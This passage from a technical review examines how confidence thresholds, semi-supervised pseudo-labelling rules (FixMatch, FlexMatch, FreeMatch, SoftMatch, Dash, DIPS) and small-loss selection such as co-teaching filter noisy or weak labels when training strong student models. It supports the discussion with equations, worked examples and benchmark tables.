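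A filter can also improve on unfiltered weak labels and still do worse than using no weak labels. Training on 1,000 gold labels and 50,000 weak labels gives an AUC of 0.857, and the filter adds at most 0.03, but the gold labels alone give 0.936. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest training one classifier only on gold labels and another almost entirely on weak labels, testing both on held-out gold labels, and adding weak labels only if the gold-only classifier scores lower. This rule was right in 39 of 42 cases on the other two datasets, including all 30 in which the effect was statistically clear.

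### Is the pool fixed, or the size of the training set?

Shi and colleagues vary the threshold on a fixed pool, so each change in threshold alters the purity, quantity and mix of questions all at once. This is the right test for a developer deciding how to use the labels at hand, but it can't show which change caused the result. Keeping the training set the same size, as in the chess experiments, isolates the effect of which labels are chosen but doesn't measure the harm from discarding the rest.

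A fixed-pool sweep is much more informative if it includes a random subset of the same size at each threshold. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes this control. The researchers ranked responses by a quality score and trained Llama-2-7B on the best 10%, then the best 20%, and so on. The ranked subsets generally beat the random ones, but performance rose, fell and then rose again as the subsets grew, so a sweep that stopped halfway would have missed the second rise. The researchers think lower-quality responses hurt performance at first, until the training set was large enough to compensate.

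Using confidence to choose which labels to replace can work no better than choosing them at random. *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026) trains small models to predict where a person in an image is looking. It replaces the low-confidence labels and compares the results with a control that replaces the same share of labels at random. Across several thresholds and two student sizes, using confidence was never significantly better, and in two cases it was significantly worse.

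### Does every student train for the same number of steps?

A stricter threshold leaves fewer training examples, so students get fewer updates if the number of passes through the data is fixed, or repeat the same examples more often if the number of updates is fixed. Both effects influence the comparison between thresholds, so interpreting a sweep requires knowing its training schedule.

*Verify Before You Distill* (2026), by the AllSpark team, shows in a sweep of thresholds that performance can still rise and then fall when the number of training steps is fixed, here at 99. The setting differs from weak supervision because the teacher is a specialist model that mostly outperforms the student, and a program checks the teacher's answers against gold answers. The teacher attempts each mathematics problem five times. If enough attempts are correct, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities.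 Otherwise, it learns by reinforcement from its own checked attempts. Problems that fail the threshold therefore stay in training, although the student learns nothing from those where its own attempts all succeed or all fail.

Requiring three correct attempts out of five worked best on all three competition tests. On problems from the Harvard–MIT tournament, the student scored 58.0 with this threshold, 54.3 with no threshold, and 52.0 when all five attempts had to be correct. The AllSpark team suggests that the strictest threshold threw away useful guidance. However, a student trained with nearly the same threshold as the best one, two correct attempts out of three, scored 55.7 on the same test. That 2.3-point difference is as large as the drop from no threshold to the strictest one, so the drop may be noise.

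In pretraining, the best filtering threshold can depend heavily on the length of training. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) ranked pairs of images and captions by quality. In the shortest training runs, keeping the top 10% to 20% worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. In runs up to 20 times longer, milder filters overtook the strict ones, because strict filtering left a small dataset that the model repeated too many times.

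For text, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) also found that the best share to keep grew with computing power, from the top 3% of documents to the top 10%. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) ran a similar sweep with a different quality score and found no clear trend after allowing for noise. It attributes the difference to the other paper's reliance on extrapolation. None of these experiments used weak labels, but repetition could cause the same problem with them, so a threshold tuned on short runs may be too strict for a long one.

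### How much of the peak is luck?

The sweeps by Shi and colleagues give one score per threshold, without error bars. Their main MATH test has only 500 questions. At an accuracy of about 33%, this gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.33\times0.67}{500}}\approx 2.1\text{ points.}$$

The 1.2-point difference between thresholds of 70% and 80% for Llama 3 is six questions, so it says little about which threshold is better.

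Reporting only the best threshold's score tends to overstate the gain. If eight thresholds were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the highest would on average be about 3 points above the true value. The bias from the choice of test questions is probably smaller, since the students answer the same questions and share many mistakes, but differences between training runs add to it. Llama 3's best score on MATH was 7.2 points above its score with naive training. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a gain that large, though it may have inflated it.

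Shi and colleagues also tested some of the DeepSeek students on the full set of 5,000 MATH questions. The 30% threshold was still better than 40% or 50%, but its student's accuracy fell from 21.2% to 19.96%, while the strong ceiling rose from 19.6% to 20.12%. PGR dropped from 1.20 to 0.99, so the student no longer appeared to beat one trained on gold labels.

In the paper's second stage, the trained student relabels the discarded questions, and its confident answers go back into the training set. On MATH, this raised Llama 3's best score from 34.4 to 35.2. That best score can mislead, because the researchers tried 15 combinations of thresholds for the two stages and only four beat the first-stage result they started from. On GSM8K, all 16 combinations did, which is much better evidence that relabelling helps there.

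Across repeated runs, a broad range of thresholds often performs about as well as the best one. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) varied the share of data kept in a synthetic dataset where only 30% of the pairs were correctly matched.

| Share kept | Mean error (× 10⁻⁴) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.76 | 4.00 |
| 10% | 11.79 | 1.20 |
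| 20% | 9.85 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 9.08 | 1.15 |
| 40% | 8.97 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 8.71 | 1.05 |
| 100% | 16.51 | 2.03 |

Keeping 20% to 50% of the data gave similar results, but keeping 1% was much worse than not filtering. Keeping half the data gave the lowest error, although at least 40% of that half must have been mismatched. The researchers tested nothing between 50% and 100%, so the best share could be above 50%.

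The best threshold can also depend on how success is measured. In *Pair-In, Pair-Out* (2026), the threshold was the share of a teacher's attempts at a question that had to be correct. As the threshold rose, the student's average accuracy over four attempts kept rising, but a measure of how well the student's attempts covered the possible answers peaked at a threshold of 50% and then fell. The researchers attribute the fall to the loss of the hardest questions.

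## How are thresholds set in semi-supervised learning, and what carries over?

The thresholds in the last section stayed fixed throughout training, and finding a good one took a sweep scored against gold labels. Researchers in semi-supervised learning have developed rules that set the threshold during training. In their setting, a model has a few gold labels, sometimes only four per class, and a large pool of unlabelled inputs. It learns from the gold labels, pseudo-labels the unlabelled inputs, and trains on the pseudo-labels it is confident about. Because the model produces these labels itself, they should improve as it learns. A weak supervisor's labels don't improve, so it isn't obvious that the same rules would help a strong student.

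### FixMatch: a fixed threshold of 0.95

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, introduced the rule that most later ones modify. For each unlabelled image, the method makes a lightly altered copy (flipped or shifted) and a heavily distorted one. Let $q_i$ be the model's class probabilities for the light copy of image $i$. If the highest of them is at least $\tau = 0.95$, that class becomes the pseudo-label $\hat y_i$, and the model trains to give the same answer for the distorted copy. With $n$ unlabelled images in the batch, the loss is

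$$L_u=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\max q_i\ge\tau]\,\big(-\log Q_i(\hat y_i)\big),$$

where $Q_i(\hat y_i)$ is the probability of the pseudo-label on the distorted copy. The full loss adds the ordinary loss on the gold labels.

The pseudo-label loss is summed over the images that pass the threshold but divided by the size of the whole batch. Few images pass early in training, so the pseudo-labels have little influence at first and gain more as the model becomes more confident. An image that fails the threshold can pass later in training, so a high threshold mostly delays the use of examples rather than excluding them permanently.

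On CIFAR-10 with 250 gold labels, a threshold of 0.95 gave the lowest error. Thresholds of 0.97 and 0.99 were nearly as good, while a low threshold raised the error by more than 1.5 points. But the threshold isn't enough on its own. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy distortion with a light one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%.

### Thresholds that follow the model's progress

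A fixed threshold treats all classes alike, although a model learns some of them much sooner than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, lower the threshold for classes the model is still struggling with. Let $\sigma_t(c)$ be the number of unlabelled images whose latest prediction above 0.95 was class $c$, and let $u_t$ be the number that have never had such a prediction. The threshold for class $c$ is

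$$T_t(c)=\frac{\beta_t(c)}{2-\beta_t(c)}\,\tau,\qquad \beta_t(c)=\frac{\sigma_t(c)}{\max\{\max_k\sigma_t(k),\,u_t\}}.$$

The best-learned class eventually gets the full threshold of 0.95, and the other classes' thresholds rise toward it as the model learns them better. Including $u_t$ keeps every threshold low at the start of training, when the counts are too small to be reliable.

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *Dash*, set a threshold on the loss instead. The model keeps an image if its loss on the distorted copy is no higher than

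$$\rho_t=\max\{1.0001\,\gamma^{-(t-1)}\hat\rho,\ 0.05\},$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the average loss on the gold labels after a short warm-up, $t$ counts the reductions, and $\gamma=1.27$. The threshold drops every nine passes through the data. If it starts at 1, it takes 13 reductions to reach the minimum of 0.05, or about 117 of the 1,024 passes. A loss of 0.05 is equivalent to a probability of 0.951, so for most of training Dash uses nearly the same number as FixMatch, applied to the harder copy of the image.

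Dash follows a timetable whether or not the model is learning on schedule. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, use running averages of the model's own predictions. The overall threshold $\tau_t$ tracks the average confidence on unlabelled images, and $\tilde p_t(c)$ tracks the average probability of class $c$:

$$\tau_t=\lambda\tau_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\frac1n\sum_i\max q_i,\qquad \tau_t(c)=\frac{\tilde p_t(c)}{\max_k\tilde p_t(k)}\,\tau_t.$$

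The constant $\lambda$ is slightly below one, so a single batch changes the averages very little. With $C$ classes, $\tau_t$ starts at $1/C$, where every prediction passes, and rises as the model becomes more confident.

All of these rules give each pseudo-label a weight of one or zero. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMatch*, replace the cut-off with a smooth curve. If $m_i$ is the confidence for image $i$, its weight is

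$$w_i=\begin{cases}\exp\left(-\dfrac{(m_i-\mu_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right) & \text{if } m_i<\mu_t,\\[2mm] 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\mu_t$ is a running average of confidence and $\sigma_t^2$ is a quarter of its running variance. SoftMatch is therefore a form of reweighting. It also adjusts the confidences for class balance, which the example below leaves out.

### One training step under each rule

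Suppose a model is learning to recognise ships, dogs and cats from 12,000 unlabelled images. With confidence above 0.95, it has labelled 4,000 images as ships, 3,000 as dogs and 2,000 as cats. Its confidence on the other 3,000 has never passed 0.95. FlexMatch then sets thresholds of 0.95 for ships, 0.57 for dogs and 0.32 for cats.

Suppose also that the running average of confidence is 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and that the average class probabilities are 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26. FreeMatch's thresholds are then 0.85, 0.72 and 0.55. The next batch has eight images.

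| Prediction | Confidence | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FreeMatch | SoftMatch weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0.99 | keep | keep | keep | 1.00 |
| Ship | 0.92 | drop | drop | keep | 1.00 |
| Dog | 0.98 | keep | keep | keep | 1.00 |
| Dog | 0.80 | drop | keep | keep | 0.82 |
| Dog | 0.70 | drop | keep | drop | 0.17 |
| Cat | 0.97 | keep | keep | keep | 1.00 |
| Cat | 0.86 | drop | keep | keep | 1.00 |
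| Cat | 0.50 | drop | keep | drop | 0.00 |

FixMatch keeps three images, FlexMatch seven and FreeMatch six. FlexMatch keeps a cat with a top probability of 0.50 and drops a ship at 0.92. It would keep any cat, because its threshold for cats is no higher than one third, and with three classes the top probability can't be below that. This helps only if the model learns cats faster from doubtful examples than from very few examples.

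Dash would need the distorted copies too. If its loss threshold had fallen to 0.30, it would keep the images whose pseudo-label still had a probability of at least 0.74 after distortion. The dog image, at 0.98 before distortion, could fall below that cutoff and be dropped.

### What the benchmarks found

Both Wang and colleagues and Chen, Tao and colleagues ran these methods with the same code, on image networks trained from scratch. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and the unlabelled part of STL-10 includes objects from outside its classes. The table gives error rates in per cent.

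| Dataset | Gold labels | FixMatch | Dash | FlexMatch | FreeMatch | SoftMatch | All labels gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 7.47 | 8.93 | 4.97 | 4.90 | 4.91 | 4.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 4.21 | 4.36 | 4.19 | 4.10 | 4.04 | 4.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 46.42 | 44.82 | 39.94 | 37.98 | 37.10 | 19.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 22.20 | 21.88 | 21.90 | 21.68 | 22.03 | 19.30 |
| SVHN | 40 | 3.81 | 2.19 | 8.19 | 1.97 | 2.33 | 2.13 |
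| SVHN | 1,000 | 1.96 | 1.97 | 6.72 | 1.96 | 2.01 | 2.13 |
| STL-10 | 40 | 35.97 | 34.52 | 29.15 | 15.56 | 21.42 | – |
| STL-10 | 1,000 | 6.25 | 6.39 | 5.77 | 5.63 | 5.73 | – |

The choice of rule matters a lot with four gold labels per class and very little with more. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 gold labels, all five methods are within 0.32 points of each other. They also beat the model trained entirely on gold labels, but that model didn't train on heavily distorted images, so its score isn't a true upper bound.

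FlexMatch does badly on SVHN. Zhang and colleagues think this is because some digits are rarer than others. The model never makes as many confident predictions for a rare digit as for a common one, so the rare digit's threshold stays low even after the model has learned it, and wrong pseudo-labels keep getting through. FreeMatch does well on SVHN, but only with its threshold restricted to between 0.90 and 0.95, which makes it almost fixed.

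Differences between implementations can be larger than differences between rules. In the original FixMatch paper, the error on CIFAR-10 with 40 gold labels was 13.81% with the same type of distortion, nearly twice the 7.47% in the table. Dash beat FixMatch in the Dash paper (13.22% against 13.81%) but lost to it in the later run. The later papers also report each run's best checkpoint, and picking it requires gold labels that a developer wouldn't have. This choice probably lowered FixMatch's reported error by only about half a point, since the median error of its last 20 checkpoints was 7.99%.

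Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of their rule separately on CIFAR-10 with 40 gold labels. Replacing the fixed 0.95 threshold with the running average lowered the error from 7.47% to 6.06%. Keeping 0.95 but scaling it for each class lowered the error to 5.13%, and doing both lowered it to 4.92%. Most of the gain therefore came from scaling by class, and adding the running average, which follows the model's overall progress, lowered the error by only another 0.2 points.

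### Do the rules still help pretrained models?

A strong student is usually extensively pretrained, unlike most of the networks in those benchmarks, but Chen, Tao and colleagues ran one set of tests on BERT, a pretrained language model. With 40 gold labels for sorting news stories by topic, the error was 17.1% for FixMatch, 15.5% for FlexMatch and 12.7% for SoftMatch. With 1,000 gold labels on Amazon and Yelp reviews, the three methods' error rates were within 0.6 points of each other on each dataset.

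*Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether semi-supervised methods beat fine-tuning on the gold labels alone. It used two pretrained vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, on six tasks that are hard for these models, such as grading eye disease and counting objects. Each task had two versions with different numbers of gold labels, from 1 to 80 per class. LoRA and AdaptFormer are methods that fine-tune only a small number of parameters. The table shows average accuracy.

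| Training method | CLIP, LoRA | CLIP, AdaptFormer | DINOv2, LoRA | DINOv2, AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels only | 55.7 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 51.6 |
| FixMatch | 53.7 | 53.7 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| FlexMatch | 56.2 | 53.9 | 48.6 | 47.8 |
| SoftMatch | 59.7 | 56.3 | 50.2 | 48.5 |
| One labeller, no threshold | 54.7 | 56.7 | 52.9 | 52.5 |
| Several labellers, no threshold | 60.5 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 61.5 |

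SoftMatch beat the gold-only baseline with CLIP, but with DINOv2 all three threshold methods did worse than not using the unlabelled images. Starting from a model already fine-tuned on gold labels didn't fix this. On one texture task, SoftMatch lowered such a model's score from 68.4% to 63.5%.

The comparison somewhat favours the baseline, which trained for 50 passes instead of 30 and had more settings to choose from. The threshold methods also kept their published defaults, including the threshold, which other researchers had chosen for networks trained from scratch. So the results don't rule out that a different threshold could have worked. The researchers also found that confidence varied widely between the fine-tuned models, so a threshold of 0.95 would be strict for one and lenient for another.

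The last two rows are the closest to weak-to-strong training. Models fine-tuned on the gold labels label the whole pool once, and a fresh copy of a pretrained model trains on all those labels with no filter. With one labeller, this beat the gold-only baseline in two columns and lost to it in two. With the averaged votes of several labellers, it beat every other method in all four columns. The gain therefore came from combining labellers, and removing the threshold made little difference by itself. But these labellers were about as capable as the student, and the averaged votes are soft labels, which already give less weight to images the labellers disagree on.

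Newer work still builds on the older methods. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) contrasts FreeMatch with FixMatch, which uses a fixed threshold, and FlexMatch, which adjusts its thresholds indirectly. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025) uses a separate foundation model, a large general-purpose pretrained model, to label the data. The labeller and student are then different models, as they are when a weak model labels data for a strong student, although a foundation model would not usually be the weaker of the two.

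### DIPS: a second measure of uncertainty

All the methods so far trust the gold labels. Seedat, Huynh and colleagues (2024), in *You can't handle the (dirty) truth*, point out that supposedly gold labels are often wrong, and that a model trained on them passes the errors on to its pseudo-labels. Their method, DIPS, filters both kinds of label using the model's behaviour over the whole of training. Let $p_e$ be the probability that the model gives an example's label at checkpoint $e$, with $E$ checkpoints in total. DIPS computes

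$$\bar P=\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e,\qquad v=\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e(1-p_e),$$

and keeps the example if the average confidence $\bar P$ is high enough and the uncertainty $v$ is low enough.

The second measure depends partly on the first, since it expands to $v=\bar P(1-\bar P)-\text{Var}(p_e)$. For a given average confidence, $v$ is therefore lower when the probabilities vary more across checkpoints. Suppose one label has a probability of 0.8 at all four checkpoints, and another has 0.2, 1, 1 and 1. Both average 0.8, but $v$ is 0.16 for the first label and 0.04 for the second. With an uncertainty threshold of 0.1, DIPS drops the first label, whose probability stayed at 0.8, and keeps the second, whose probability rose to 1 after the first checkpoint.

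The identity also implies that if DIPS requires an average confidence of at least 0.8, $v$ can't exceed 0.16, so an uncertainty threshold above 0.16 removes no further labels. A much stricter uncertainty threshold does more of the filtering than the confidence threshold. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, though, because a label that the model consistently gives a probability of 0.05 also has a low $v$ of 0.0475.

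Seedat and colleagues added DIPS to five pseudo-labelling methods on 12 datasets of tabular records, such as medical and financial data, and accuracy rose in almost every case. With DIPS, two of the methods needed 60% to 70% fewer gold labels to reach the same accuracy. The variance between the methods also fell from 0.46 to 0.14, so cleaning the starting labels may matter more than the choice of pseudo-labelling rule. On CIFAR-10 images with real human labelling errors and 1,000 labels, DIPS raised FixMatch's accuracy from 82.6% to 85.2%.

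### What changes when the labeller doesn't learn

A weak supervisor labels the pool once, so its confidence in each label never changes. The rules above mostly stop adapting when applied to these fixed scores. FlexMatch's counts stop changing after one pass through the data, leaving a fixed threshold for each class. FreeMatch's running average settles at the supervisor's average confidence, and SoftMatch becomes a fixed weighting curve.

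The threshold may also settle too slowly to be useful. The image benchmarks ran for about a million steps, while Shi and colleagues' MATH experiments ran for about 94 updates on the full pool. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, the supervisor's average confidence is 0.85, and $\lambda=0.999$, the value SoftMatch uses for its running averages. FreeMatch's overall threshold would start at 0.50 and reach only 0.53 after 94 updates, so it would filter out almost nothing.

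The reasons for particular thresholds also change when the weak labels are fixed. FixMatch can use a threshold of 0.95 because a dropped image returns to training once the model's confidence on it is high enough. A weak label below the threshold never returns, so the same threshold discards far more of the data. FlexMatch lowers the threshold for difficult classes because the early pseudo-labels only have to get the model started, and better ones will replace them. If a weak supervisor has low confidence on a class, lowering the threshold admits doubtful labels that will not improve. This may still be worthwhile, since the theory of Lang and colleagues suggests that removing a whole region of inputs is risky.

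In semi-supervised learning, a model that trains on its own mistakes becomes more confident in them, so more of the same mistakes pass the threshold. This is less of a danger in weak-to-strong training, because training the student doesn't make the weak supervisor more confident. But semi-supervised learning has gold labels in every batch to help correct the model, and weak-to-strong training usually has none.

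A threshold that follows learning progress therefore has to use the student's confidence, but the student can be confident in a different answer from the weak label. This can't happen in FixMatch, where the label and the confidence come from the same prediction. For example, the student can give 97% probability to no when the weak label is yes. A rule based only on the student's level of confidence keeps this example and trains the student on yes, the answer to which it gave 3% probability.

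The developer could instead use the student's probability for the weak label, as a version of Dash or DIPS would. This means selecting labels by the student's training loss, and it drops labels to which the student gives a low probability, including correct ones that it hasn't learned yet. Dash would also need some gold labels to set its starting threshold. Alternatively, the developer could replace the weak label with the student's own answer when the student is confident, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* does. The student then trains partly on its own answers, which again risks reinforcing its mistakes.

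It also isn't clear whether the threshold should become stricter or more lenient during training. Dash and FreeMatch start out lenient and become stricter. This could suit weak labels, because networks tend to learn the real patterns first and memorise wrong labels later, when a strict threshold protects against it. But RAVEN's warm-up, which improved its results, does the reverse by starting with only the examples on which all the supervisors agree. This protects a student whose own judgement on the task isn't yet reliable.

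The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues directly tests a threshold that adapts to the student. It mixes the loss on the weak label with the loss on the student's own current answer, and the weight on the student's answer rises over the first 20% of training. For yes-or-no questions, the method converts the student's probabilities into answers using a threshold reset for every batch so that half the answers are yes. With the smallest supervisors and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The threshold is only used to determine the student's answer. The comparison with naive training also doesn't separate the effect of the moving threshold from that of training the student on its own answers.

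## Can the student's own training loss reveal wrong weak labels?

The student's loss on a weak label is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the student gives to that label. The loss is 0.05 at a probability of 0.95 and 2.3 at a probability of 0.10, so a high loss means that the student disagrees with the label. Small-loss selection, which keeps the examples with the lowest current loss, treats such disagreement as a sign of a labelling error, so it needs no confidence score from the supervisor. (Dash, in the last section, applied a similar rule to pseudo-labels.)

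Networks tend to learn regular patterns, which many examples support, before they memorise random errors. After the student has learned the patterns but before it memorises the errors, correct labels mostly have a low loss and wrong ones a high loss. Once it has memorised its training set, every label has a low loss, so the loss no longer reveals which labels are wrong.

### Co-teaching

As in semi-supervised learning, a network that selects its own training examples can reinforce its own mistakes. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, tried to prevent this with two networks that have the same architecture but different random starting weights. Each mini-batch involves three steps:

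1. Both networks compute their loss on every example.
2. Each network selects the share $R(T)$ of examples on which its own loss is lowest.
3. Each network trains on the examples that the other one selected.

The share falls during training according to

$$R(T)=1-\tau\cdot\min\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\,1\right),$$

where $T$ counts passes through the data and $\tau$ is the forget rate, the share of examples that the networks eventually ignore. Han and colleagues set $\tau$ to the true share of wrong labels, which they assumed the developer knows, and $T_k$ to 10. If half the labels are wrong, the networks ignore 5% of each batch after the first pass, 25% after the fifth and 50% from the tenth onward. The schedule starts leniently because the networks have not yet memorised any errors.

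Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong and the forget rate has reached 25%. Each network then selects six examples from a batch of eight.

| Example | Label | Loss, network A | Loss, network B | A selects | B selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.05 | 0.11 | yes | yes |
| 2 | correct | 0.11 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| 3 | correct | 0.16 | 0.22 | yes | yes |
| 4 | correct | 0.22 | 0.16 | yes | yes |
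| 5 | correct | 0.36 | 0.29 | yes | yes |
| 6 | correct, but hard | 1.20 | 0.92 | no | no |
| 7 | wrong | 2.30 | 0.69 | no | yes |
| 8 | wrong | 0.51 | 1.90 | yes | no |

Network A has started to learn the wrong label on example 8. On its own it would keep training on that label, but B's selection leaves example 8 out. B's selection also includes example 7, which has a wrong label and which A would have dropped. A gives that label a probability of 0.10, so its push on A has a strength of 0.90, more than the five correct labels combined (0.80). Han and colleagues argue that a network trained mostly on correct labels can absorb an occasional push like this. Both networks also drop example 6, whose label is correct.

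They tested the method on image networks trained from scratch, after flipping some labels either to a random class or always to the same neighbouring class. The table gives test accuracy. The one-network method is a version of MentorNet that also selects examples by low loss.

| Dataset and flipped labels | Naive training | One network | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% to a random class | 76.3 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
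| CIFAR-10, 50% to a random class | 48.9 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 45% to one class | 49.5 | 58.1 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% to a random class | 47.6 | 52.1 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% to a random class | 25.2 | 39.0 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 45% to one class | 32.0 | 31.6 | 34.8 |

When the wrong labels are random classes, most of the gain comes from selecting examples by loss, and Co-teaching's second network adds two or three points. The results are less consistent when the errors follow a pattern. The second network then adds 14.5 points on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the whole method gains only 2.8 points over naive training. Even at the time, Co-teaching wasn't always the best method. With 20% of labels flipped at random, a method that corrects the loss using estimated flipping rates beat it, reaching 84.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.9% on CIFAR-100.

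The forget rate is another form of threshold, and performance depends heavily on it. Han and colleagues varied it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Forget rate, as a multiple of the true error rate | 45% to one class | 50% to a random class | 20% to a random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 75.9 | 94.9 |
| 0.75 | 77.9 | 82.0 | 96.3 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 91.3 | 97.3 |
| 1.25 | 97.9 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
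| 1.5 | 69.5 | 79.4 | 99.4 |

Ignoring somewhat more labels than were wrong worked better than ignoring exactly that share, probably because correct labels are plentiful on such an easy task. When the share ignored was 1.5 times the error rate, accuracy collapsed in the two noisier cases. Han and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of data, but the networks still selected about a third or a quarter of the 60,000 images, which should be enough for handwritten digits. The selection may instead have removed whole classes, since the two scores are close to the 70% and 80% expected from networks that recognise only seven or eight of the ten digits.

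A developer without gold labels doesn't know the error rate, and a guess that is 50% too high or too low could lower performance by 10 to 20 points. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which applies co-teaching to telescope images, lists the unknown error rate as a practical limitation. It also warns that the rule can discard informative images of real events instead of mislabelled ones.

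### When does a low loss mean a correct label?

Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, worked out conditions under which the rule is sound. Let $T_{ij}$ be the probability that an input of true class $i$ gets the label $j$, and assume that this depends only on the class and not on the particular input. The network with the lowest expected loss on the noisy labels then gives label $k$ a probability of $T_{ik}$ for every input of class $i$. Among the examples labelled $k$, the correct ones therefore have a loss of $-\log T_{kk}$, and those that really belong to class $i$ have a loss of $-\log T_{ik}$. The correct labels have the lower loss if

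$$T_{ii}>\max\left\{\max_{j\neq i}T_{ij},\ \max_{j\neq i}T_{ji}\right\}\quad\text{for every class } i.$$

With two classes and 20% of labels flipped at random, the losses at the minimum are 0.22 for correct labels and 1.61 for wrong ones. A real network won't reach the minimum exactly, but wrong labels still have higher losses if its probabilities are all within $\tfrac12(T_{kk}-T_{ik})$ (0.3 in this example) of the ideal ones. The result only compares examples with the same label.

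Experiments on CIFAR-10 matched the theory. When at least half of a class's labels were flipped to one other class, which breaks the condition, wrong labels could have a lower loss than correct ones. When the condition held, training on more of the noisy data brought the network closer to the ideal one and made the selection more accurate.

Gui and colleagues also compared several ways of training on the noisy labels. Their own method ranks the examples within each class by average loss over all of training. An extended version treats the unselected images as unlabelled data and trains on those too. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The structured errors confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs.

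| Training method | 50% uniform noise | 40% to one class | 40% structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, end of training | 55.2 | 56.1 | 75.8 |
| Naive, stopped at the best validation score | 84.9 | 83.2 | 86.6 |
| Co-teaching | 85.1 | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| Average loss, class by class | 87.9 | 86.6 | 87.9 |
| The same, plus unselected images as unlabelled data | 93.3 | 88.9 | 90.6 |

Stopping naive training at the right time worked as well as co-teaching in the first column and much better in the other two. Co-teaching mainly protects against memorisation during long training runs, which lasted hundreds of passes in the original experiments. Strong students usually train for only one to three passes, so they need that protection less.

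The more serious problem is that Gui and colleagues assume errors depend only on the class, and leave other kinds of error to future work. A weak supervisor's errors depend on the question. If it always gives the same answer to the same question, the network with the lowest expected loss reproduces every answer, right or wrong, with a loss of zero. Getting closer to that network improves the selection when errors are random, but makes the losses useless when the student can predict the supervisor's errors.

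Small-loss selection can even favour wrong labels. Suppose the supervisor gets 90% of one kind of question wrong, and the student learns to recognise this kind of question and fit its labels. The wrong labels then have a loss of about 0.11 and the few correct ones a loss of 2.30, so selection keeps the wrong labels and drops the correct ones.

### Does a strong student learn the supervisor's errors early?

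A student might still learn the task before it learns the errors. Burns and colleagues tested this with several sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of error. When the errors were random, the student often kept improving throughout training. When the researchers flipped the labels of the longest questions, which are easy to recognise, the student learned the errors much faster. With a real weak supervisor, the student often improved for a while, then began to learn the supervisor's errors. So the loss could be informative for a while, but how long depends on how easy the errors are to learn.

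The period when training loss can reveal wrong labels can be very short. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data. Every example is new during the first pass, so the student can't have memorised individual labels. It must have learned what kinds of mistake the supervisor makes, and so may have a low loss even on wrong labels it has never trained on. In such cases, Co-teaching's ten-pass schedule would start filtering far too late.

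On the language benchmarks, stopping training at the best point according to gold labels gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping according to held-out weak labels. Weak labels alone therefore don't locate the best stopping point well.

A calculation shows how the meaning of a disagreement changes. Suppose 80% of the weak labels on yes-or-no questions are correct, and a developer drops every label that disagrees with the student's current answer.

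| Student | Labels dropped | Dropped labels that are wrong | Wrong labels removed | Purity of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% accurate, errors unrelated to the supervisor's | 38% | 37% | 70% | 90% |
| 90% accurate, errors unrelated to the supervisor's | 26% | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| 84% accurate, has learned most of the supervisor's errors | 8% | 75% | 30% | 85% |

The first student is at an early stage, and most of the labels it disagrees with are correct ones it hasn't learned yet. The third student's disagreements usually indicate a wrong label, but it now agrees with most of the wrong labels, so the filter misses them. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) describes the same trade-off for images. If selection starts too early, the network hasn't yet fitted the correct labels, and if too late, it has already overfitted the wrong ones.

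Correct labels with a high loss are often on hard questions, and removing them can hurt the student. Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles, using gold labels. The models did well on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Small-loss selection could similarly skew a training set toward easy questions, even if every label it kept were correct.

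### Evidence from language models

Language models can tolerate a fair number of random label errors without any filtering. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped labels at random in a set of positive and negative reviews and measured accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
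| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
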